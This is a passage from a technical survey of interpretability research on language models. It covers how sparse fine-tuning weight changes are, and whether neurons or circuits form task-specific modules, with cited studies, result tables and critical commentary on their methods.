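| Model and training method | Parameters (billions) | Weights changed by more than 0.00001 (%) | Weights changed by more than 0.00000001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, DPO | 8 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | 7 | 31 | 32 |
| Eurus, KTO | 7 | 4 | 28 |
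| Math-Shepherd Mistral, PPO | 7 | 19 | 48 |
| Eurus 2, PRIME | 7 | 23 | 25 |

The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and projections, and only the normalisation weights stayed almost unchanged. No kind of projection stood out, unlike in Shao and Wu's comparison of models trained on worked solutions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. This was enough to match the first run's average score and slightly exceed it, with 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. They also report that the two runs produced nearly identical models, with 90.5% of the weights matching for PRIME, but most of this agreement is automatic because the weights frozen in the second run were those that had ended up unchanged in the first. If the first run changed about 23% of the weights, as in the public PRIME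 model, about two fifths of those weights ended up with different values the second time.

They also compared the sets between training runs on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using the same one-sided measure of agreement as for grafts. The figures in brackets are what random sets of the same sizes would give.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in run 1 and run 2 (%) | Share of run 1's set also in run 2's (%) | Share of run 2's set also in run 1's (%) |
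|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 and 36.7 | 60.5 (36.7) | 60.6 (36.7) |
| Training data | 36.7 and 14.6 | 26.7 (14.6) | 67.1 (36.7) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9 and 23.0 | 59.1 (23.0) | 33.2 (12.9) |

All the overlaps are well above chance, but the last column gives no sign that the sets belong to particular tasks. If they did, new data should reduce the overlap more than a new seed does. Run 1 shared 60.6% of the set from run 2, which differed only in seed, and 67.1% of the set from the run with different data. The second figure may be higher because that run changed fewer weights, probably the ones that change most easily.

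In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, the Jaccard index between the sets of changed weights was 0.55–0.60 for each kind of projection, compared with 0.37–0.47 by chance. They conclude that the starting model largely determines where changes appear. The overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the model without changing its outputs. The shared set therefore depends on the coordinates used to store the weights, which makes it a poor candidate for a functional module.

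### Changes too small to store

Some of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of each weight, and the stored value changes only when the precise one has moved about half a step. With a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 updates in the same direction. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) calls this "weight sticking" and identifies it as a cause of slower learning.

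In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each training step, about 99% of the stored weight values stayed the same, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient.

Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Citing Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025), they also report that it mostly vanishes with 32-bit weights, although performance does not improve. They think rounding cannot explain all of the sparsity, because small updates that keep pointing in the same direction add up in the precise copy of the weights.

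Rounding could also inflate the overlap between runs. The smallest change that survives rounding is roughly proportional to the size of the weight, so the same small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one. Two runs from the same model start with the same small weights, so they would probably share more changed weights than expected by chance even if their updates were unrelated. A fairer comparison would use random sets with the same mix of large and small weights.

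### Do different tasks change different weights?

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the weight changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001. The changes from supervised fine-tuning were far more alike.

Weight changes that are nearly unrelated in direction do not show that the tasks use separate modules. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models that had both learned mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and their changes were also nearly unrelated in direction. Two random directions in a space with 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, so unrelated changes would give a value this low. The differences between runs also matter when models are merged. Merging these two models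 produced one that was worse at school mathematics than they were on average, while merging two supervised models improved accuracy.

Counts of shared parts give a less extreme picture:

- *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared four models trained on different subjects and selected the 10% of neurons that changed most in each layer. The average Jaccard index was below 0.19 for every pair. This is described as weak overlap, but chance would give only 0.05. An index of 0.19 would mean that the two sets had about a third of their neurons in common.
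- *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on different subjects changed about 30% of the weights on average, with more overlap than between random sets of that size.
- *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found an overlap of 35–45% between agents trained to use different computer programs.

The last of these papers suggests that shared changes may explain why training on one program also helped with others. But in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), high overlap between the components important to two tasks was associated with greater losses on the second task. Overlap shows that two tasks may interact, but not whether they will help or harm each other.

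Changed weights may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared the 1% of channels in Qwen2.5 7B whose weights changed most in fine-tuning with the 1% whose activity differed most, and found an overlap of only 3.8–5.6%. Methods that look for important parts directly can give more task-specific results. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that few of the most important heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were shared by most of six instruction-following tasks.

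### More than one set can be enough

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a unique set. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained the model by reinforcement learning. They did this with 20 random sets, using models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all the sets did as well as training every weight, or better, although any two sets barely overlapped (a Jaccard index of about 0.005). Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

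Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of weights mattered more. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and chose the weights by their Fisher information before training:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ is the model's own answer. If $F_i$ is small, changing weight $i$ slightly has little effect on the probability of the model's usual answers. The expected gradient for that weight is also small, unless the training signal is very strong. Training the 0.1% of weights with the highest $F_i$ gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and random sets did much worse. Adewuyi and colleagues used learning rates at least 100 times higher for their random sets than for full training,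 which may explain part of the disagreement.

A random set of weights can work when trained but fail when grafted, because training can find new values for whichever weights are available. A graft has to use values that the model learned while all its other weights were changing too. Grafting is therefore better evidence of where a particular fine-tuned model holds its new skill, while training a small set shows only that the skill can be learned there.

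A graft may not be the only small set of weights that can restore a skill. The search returns a small set because the researchers limit its size, and it stops at one answer. If two separate groups of 5,000 weights could each restore the skill, the search might find only one of them, or a mixture of both. Researchers could check this directly by resetting only the grafted weights in the fine-tuned model to their original values. If the model could still do the task, the other changes from fine-tuning would be enough on their own.

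## Which neurons 46 tasks share

Panigrahi and colleagues found small sets of weights that hold what a model learns in fine-tuning. Han and colleagues looked for similarly small sets of neurons in existing models without training them further, and in August 2026 they reported which neurons mattered most for each of 46 tasks. Two tasks of the same kind shared about four times as many of these neurons as two tasks of different kinds, and disabling one task's neurons mostly harmed performance on similar tasks.

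This is much better evidence for functional modules than the communities of whole projections in Llama 2. But the six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, and studies of models with 7 or 8 billion have had more mixed results.

The tasks cover four domains. Eight are about language, such as choosing the right verb form, and 20 are about formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. Nine are about physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine are about social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each domain corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain. But for many of the tasks, nobody has used a brain scanner to check which network people use, so the researchers assigned those tasks by judgement.

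### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, the next word should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly. They excluded a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of its pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

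To see whether a neuron matters for this choice, an experimenter could run the model on the "keys" prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the "key" prompt, and measure how far the preference for "are" falls. The largest of the six models has 2.5 million neurons, so testing them one at a time would take 2.5 million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates slopes. The score for neuron $i$ is

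$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

$z_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $L$ is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". Like LLM-Pruner's scores, the slope only approximates the real effect and can be wrong when that effect is nonlinear.

These three neurons are invented:

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Slope | Score |
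|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and affects the verb. Neuron B also responds to the plural, but the rest of the model hardly uses it to choose the verb. Neuron C affects the verb but is equally active for both prompts, so it scores zero. It could still be essential, perhaps because it signals that a verb should come next.

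Attribution patching therefore finds the neurons that contribute to the difference between two answers and misses those that act the same way on both prompts. The neurons that every task needs are likely to be among those it misses, so the domains may share more neurons than the scores indicate.

Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. They measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, so a neuron's earlier response to the word "keys" doesn't count. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

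### Overlap within and between domains

The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. An index of 12.9% means that two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons, and 3.0% means about 6%. Even tasks in the same domain therefore had mostly different top neurons. Random sets of this size would have an index of only about 0.05%, so tasks in different domains still shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

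The difference appeared in all six models, and the ratio between the two kinds of overlap ranged from 3.5 to 5.9. Most of the important neurons for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, and only the language tasks also had many in early layers.

Han and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, whereas the communities of skills in Llama 2 scored close to 0. However, the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, and sorting only the tasks they had chosen could not have revealed a module for a skill that none of those tasks tested.

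### Disabling one task's neurons

To test whether tasks also depend on the neurons they share, the researchers disabled the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points if they were not.

The domains differed a great deal:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains | Points lost when other domains' neurons are disabled |
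|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning has the most weight in the overall average because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, or 66%. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

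Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation. Disabling language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks outside the domain by 0.5, while disabling formal reasoning neurons hurt formal reasoning tasks more than language tasks. Language is the most separate of the four domains, measured by either neuron overlap or the damage from disabling neurons.

The case for a social module is much weaker. Disabling one social task's neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9 points. Neither comparison with other domains was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.074 for damage to other domains and 0.146 for damage from them). The social tasks may have too little in common, since they range from guessing an emotion to deciding which of two people is the other's boss. The small number of social tasks is probably not the main reason, because language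 has only eight tasks and both of its comparisons were clearly significant.

In a free-form example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but described the physics correctly. When they instead set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and the researchers had to disable 5% of the neurons, 50 times as many as in the main experiment, to make the effect visible.

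### Wider sets are less specialised

The top 0.1% cutoff for neurons is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis with smaller and larger sets. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over all six models and the losses are for Qwen2.5 32B. The losses weight each domain equally, so they are lower than in the main result. The chance column is the Jaccard index for two random sets of the same size.

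| Neurons selected (%) | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap between domains (%) | Ratio | Chance overlap (%) | Points lost within domains | Points lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Chance explains little of the decline in the ratio, though Han and colleagues point out that some decline is inevitable because larger sets overlap more by chance. Subtracting the chance overlap at 5% leaves 11.5% within domains and 7.6% between domains, and the ratio is still only 1.5.

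The last two columns show that disabling 5% of the neurons did more than twice as much damage within a domain as disabling 0.1%, so tasks depend on many neurons outside the top 0.1%. These additional neurons are much more widely shared. The models seem to have a few specialised neurons for each domain and a larger number that serve several domains, with no sharp boundary between the two groups.

### Three ways to disable a neuron

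In the main experiment, "disabling" a neuron meant giving it the value it had on the other prompt in the pair. This keeps activations within their normal range, but it also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. For example, a neuron that normally supports "are" would instead support "is".

Han and colleagues compared this method with two others in Qwen2.5 32B. One replaced each activation with its average over a large body of text, and the other set it to zero. Each cell below lists two losses in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

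| Domain | Value from the other prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, but the size of the effect depended on the method. Removing a neuron's information, instead of reversing it, lowered within-domain accuracy by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. The model kept most of its accuracy without another task's top neurons, so these neurons contribute to their domain but are seldom essential to it.

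The first method also can't show that a task needs a neuron if that neuron has the same value for both prompts, because swapping the values changes nothing. Zeroing and averaging don't have this problem, and they too had almost no effect on other domains. But in all three cases the researchers disabled only neurons that attribution patching had selected, so they would never have disabled a neuron like C in the earlier example.

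### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

Tasks in the same domain may share neurons only because their prompts contain similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

The same analysis was run on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The model got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant, so the three reasoning domains, where the model failed most pairs, did not separate clearly.

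This is useful evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the groups, but the contrast is smaller than the researchers suggest. They call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, yet the effect size they report is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as in ability. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

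Second, they tried to recover the four domains from the prompts, using four measures of how similar two tasks' prompts are. Sentence embeddings, which turn the meaning of a whole prompt into a list of numbers, did best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, well below the 0.78 from shared neurons. Averaged word meanings scored 0.36, shared vocabulary 0.12, and Qwen's own input embeddings 0.04.

They also estimated that, after allowing for similar prompts, being in the same domain raises the overlap between two tasks by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the measures of prompt similarity. With sentence embeddings, the increase was only 0.14, though still statistically significant, so similar meaning may account for a good part of the pattern.

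None of these measures compares the format of the tasks or their answers. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a question, and many of the formal tasks have numerical answers. Two tasks could share neurons because both have numerical answers, even if the model calculates them in different ways. Arithmetic problems written in digits and in words did share neurons, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Asking the same questions in several formats, including some with yes-or-no answers, would test it properly.

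### Overlap before training

An untrained model is an even stricter control than GPT-2 because it has no skills. Li and Li (*Pre-carved Niches*, 2026) applied attribution patching to a randomly initialised copy of Pythia, an open model with 410 million parameters, and then followed the model through the first steps of training. They used 14 tasks modelled on those of Han and colleagues and kept the top 1% of neurons for each task (983 of 98,304).

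Before any training, two grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with 1% for random sets. Both tasks require the model to match a word such as "this" or "these" with a noun. One uses regular nouns, as in "that boy" and "those boys", and the other uses irregular nouns, as in "that axis" and "those axes". Their overlap is about 8% as a Jaccard index, though the larger sets make this hard to compare directly with Han and colleagues' figures.

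A third task puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes". It shared less than 3% of its neurons with either of the others, and none of its top neurons were in the first layer. The test's design may explain this. In the first two tasks, the prompt ends with "that" or "those", so the two versions differ at the token where the researchers measure activations, and the same random neurons receive the same difference in both tasks. In the third task, both versions end with the same adjective. Pythia's first feedforward stage receives only the current token as input, so its neurons have identical activations for both versions and score zero.

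Li and Li do not settle on a cause, partly because inserting a random word instead of the adjective did not have the same effect. This explanation would fit that result only if the inserted words differed between the two versions.

Either way, a high overlap between two tasks does not by itself show that the model has learned to use the same neurons for both. This matters most for closely related tasks. Han and colleagues' eight language tasks include all three of these, so some of the overlap within that domain may have little to do with learning.

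The result does not undermine the rest of the 46-task study. A random network has no abilities to lose, so overlap before training cannot explain why disabling neurons harmed some tasks more than others. Li and Li also did not find the other domains in the untrained model. For almost all of the first 85 training steps, the four physical tasks overlapped with one another no more than with tasks in other domains. The model was also not yet learning to do those four tasks.

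Training also greatly increased the original overlap. The two grammar tasks shared 53–61% of their top neurons after about 80 steps. The overlap jumped around steps 19 and 80, and in a second training run similar jumps came a few steps earlier or later.

Han and colleagues suggest that a model keeps different kinds of reasoning in separate neurons so that learning one does not disrupt another. Li and Li reply that the division cannot originate this way because it exists before training starts. But one overlapping pair of grammar tasks is far from a division into four domains, so interference during training could still explain most of what Han and colleagues found. Repeating the 46-task analysis on untrained copies of the large models would show how much of the overlap exists before training.

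### Language-selective units in 7-billion-parameter models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the most closely related experiments on Llama 2 7B in *The LLM Language Network*. They borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, and looked for units that were more active for the sentences.

Each of their units is a coordinate of the residual stream at the end of a particular layer, not a neuron in a feedforward layer. Llama 2 7B therefore has 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, units. The researchers disabled up to 1% of the units, or 1,310, and scored the models on three collections of language tests. The table gives the average scores for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

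| Model | Intact | 0.125% of units disabled, language-selective | 1% disabled, language-selective | 1% disabled, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Disabling 163 units in Llama 2 7B lowered its score by more than 20 points, whereas disabling eight times as many random units lowered it by less than 2. Disabling a functional module for language should also leave other skills mostly intact, but this experiment can't show that because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand a question on any subject. With those units disabled, several models produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox". In Han and colleagues'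 experiment, by contrast, disabling the neurons for a language task barely affected reasoning.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation for the damage. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even small errors in their values can ruin the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that the search for large differences between sentences and made-up words would tend to pick these units, and that setting them to zero would badly damage the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

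AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of the spread. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so large activations alone would not put a unit at the top of the ranking. Some of the selected units could still be outliers for other reasons, and comparing them with random units of similar size would settle this.

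### Mixed results for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support demanding calculation and units that support theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. To find the calculation units, they compared activations during hard and easy sums. To find the theory of mind units, they compared activations during ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs or maps. They then disabled the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics (MATH) and on questions about where a character thinks an object is (ToMi). Guessing would give 25% on MATH and 50% on ToMi.

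| Model (chat or instruction-tuned version) | MATH: intact | MATH: selected units disabled | MATH: random units disabled | ToMi: intact | ToMi: selected units disabled | ToMi: random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.8 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
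| Gemma 1.1 7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 78.1 | 69.9 | 72.5 |

Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B scored close to chance on both tests before any units were disabled, so their results can't be used as evidence about reasoning modules. In the other four models, disabling the units selected for mathematics lowered scores by at most 2.6 points more than disabling random units. The theory-of-mind units had a larger effect relative to random ones. Disabling them lowered Mistral 7B's score by 6 points more than disabling random units, but in Qwen2.5 7B the difference was only 0.4 points.

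The researchers expected units for demanding calculation to matter more as problems got harder. They report this pattern in three models, of which only Gemma has 7 billion parameters. Gemma's scores give little support for the pattern, since disabling the selected units lowered them by 4.4 points on the easiest problems and 3.3 on the hardest.

Han and colleagues may have found clearer reasoning modules partly because of their choice of contrast. A unit can be more active during hard sums simply because the numbers are longer. Attribution patching also requires that changing the neuron would affect the answer. But Han and colleagues also used different models and tasks, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

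### Circuits for formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues used a method closer to attribution patching on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 2 2B. They compared five formal tasks, which test grammar and word meaning, with five functional tasks, which use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds which object.

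For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost alone. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feedforward stages. To test one, they run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", but everything outside the circuit receives information from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains what the model needs, the answer should still be "are". They measure this by faithfulness:

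$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer. If $m$ is 0.8 in the intact model and −0.7 when the whole model receives the wrong prompt, a circuit that gives 0.65 has a faithfulness of (0.65 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7), or 90%. Hanna and colleagues kept adding the most important connections until faithfulness reached 85%. On average, the circuits needed between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

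The circuits did not overlap by domain as the neurons in Han and colleagues' study did. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. Some groups of tasks overlapped more. For example, three tasks about keeping track of people or objects in a short text had an average overlap of 0.27. But the formal tasks did not share one distinct set of connections.

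The researchers then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits for formal tasks had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and circuits for functional tasks had a median of 0.14 on other functional tasks. When they tested circuits from one group on tasks from the other, the medians for the two directions were 0.01 and 0.05. When they sorted the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks formed one cluster. The separation also appeared when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of each component's output.

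This is modest evidence of some division between grammar and other uses of language at 7 and 8 billion parameters. A faithfulness of 0.11 means one grammar task's circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another. In the version published in March 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found more sharing within a narrower area in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven open models and found that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb, drew on the same units.

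The size of the sets may explain some of the difference from the 46-task study. A circuit has to include nearly everything that separates the right answer from the wrong one, while the top 0.1% of neurons include only the most important part of that. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to 5%, their ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap also fell to 1.4. The functional tasks in the circuit study also include both reasoning and factual recall, which Han and colleagues would put in different groups or leave out.

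In Llama 2, every circuit for every task included every feedforward stage, so the tasks did not differ in which whole feedforward stages they used.

### Why whole matrices can hide specialised neurons

The top 0.1% of Llama 2 7B's neurons would be about 352. If they were spread evenly, each layer would have 11 of them among its 11,008 neurons, and they would make up 0.1% of each feedforward projection.

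If arithmetic and grammar used completely different neurons, 11 for each in every layer, removing 20% of each layer's neurons would spare different neurons for each task. But every feedforward projection would have the same sparsity, so the two tasks would be indistinguishable in a network like Bhandari and colleagues'.

Tasks would be only slightly easier to separate if their neurons were spread unevenly across layers. Suppose all the arithmetic neurons are in the first 16 layers and all the grammar neurons are in the last 16, with 22 per layer. If those neurons survive in addition to the 80% that would have survived anyway, the projections in one half of the model keep 80.2% of their weights and those in the other keep 80.0%. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' lists of surviving fractions would be about 0.999998. Real domains would be even harder to separate, since Han and colleagues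 found that they mostly occupy the same layers.

Disabling a whole matrix would not separate them either. Even if no two of the 46 tasks shared a top neuron, their top neurons would total at most 506 per layer, or 4.6%. Zeroing the layer's gate projection would disable every neuron in the layer, including the at least 95% that are not top neurons for any task.

Larger sets would affect each matrix more, but they are less specialised. The top 5% would contain about 550 neurons per layer, and at that size the sets in the 46-task study overlapped almost as much between domains as within them.

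The near-zero agreement that Bhandari and colleagues found in Llama 2 is therefore compatible with specialised neurons inside its matrices. Llama 2 7B may not have them, though, because the smallest model in the 46-task study was more than three times as large and much newer. Attribution patching would take little compute on Llama 2 7B, but the model might fail the 60% accuracy requirement on many of the reasoning tasks, leaving too few to compare. A newer model of the same size, such as Qwen2.5 7B, would be a better model to search for reasoning modules.

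## Finding modules without naming the skills first

The studies in the previous section began with tasks that people had chosen, so they could not reveal a module for a skill that no task tested. Task labels can also hide a module that several tasks share. Suppose one group of neurons closes brackets in computer code, equations and ordinary prose. A comparison of code with prose would count these neurons as overlap between two skills, but would not show that they close brackets.

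In an unsupervised search, researchers record a model's activity on a large collection of text and look for groups of parts that repeatedly act together. They work out what each group does only afterwards. They still choose the text, what counts as acting together, and often the number of groups, so some human assumptions remain.

### Sorting neurons and inputs together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into modules. They grouped the inputs at the same time, so each module pairs a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of inputs $S_k$ that activate them strongly.

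They first averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the tokens of an input. They then rescaled the averages so that every neuron had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all inputs. If $A_{ij}$ is the result for neuron $i$ and input $j$, a value of 2 means that the neuron is two standard deviations more active than usual. The search maximises the product of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{activation}}\times\underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}}_{\text{balance}}$$

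The first term is the average activation over all pairs of neuron and input in the same module. The second is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the $K$ modules, which prevents one huge module and several tiny ones. If 100 neurons and 100 inputs are divided evenly between two modules, each module has size 50 × 50, so the second term is 2,500. If one module has 90 of both and the other has 10, the sizes are 8,100 and 100, and the second term falls to 198. The uneven division would need an average activation almost 13 times as high to get the same score, so the method would probably miss a model's real modules if their sizes differed greatly.

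The algorithm, IterD, works in four steps:

1. A simple clustering method such as K-means provides a first division into $K$ modules.
2. With the inputs fixed, IterD takes the neurons one at a time. It calculates the objective with the neuron in each module and moves it to the best one before going on to the next neuron.
3. With the neurons fixed, it does the same for the inputs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

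The search can stop at a division that no single move improves, even if a very different division would score higher. The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it cannot measure how much modules overlap. Even a general-purpose neuron with nearly the same activity on every input is placed in a module, based on small fluctuations that the rescaling magnifies.

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. They measured the objective and how well a linear classifier could predict which of seven categories an input came from, using the modules' average activity on that input. They tested the classifier on 1,400 new inputs, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B with three of the six methods. Spectral co-clustering, like IterD, groups neurons and inputs together.

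| Modules | Objective (millions): K-means | Objective: co-clustering | Objective: IterD | Accuracy (%): K-means | Accuracy: co-clustering | Accuracy: IterD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.6 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 51.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 75.4 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 81.8 |

IterD had the highest objective, as expected, because it is the only method designed to maximise it. Its higher accuracy is better evidence that its modules are informative, though with 20 modules a faster version of K-means came within 2 points. Co-clustering scored higher than K-means on the objective at all four sizes but was less accurate each time, so a higher objective does not guarantee more informative modules. A comparison with random groups of neurons would have been useful, because even their average activity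 might show whether an input is code or a translation.

The modules reflect real structure in the activations. With five modules, the activation term for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.445, whereas independent random noise would give about 0.03. Large groups of neurons therefore respond to the same inputs, but this result doesn't explain why.

### What appears at 10, 15 and 20 modules

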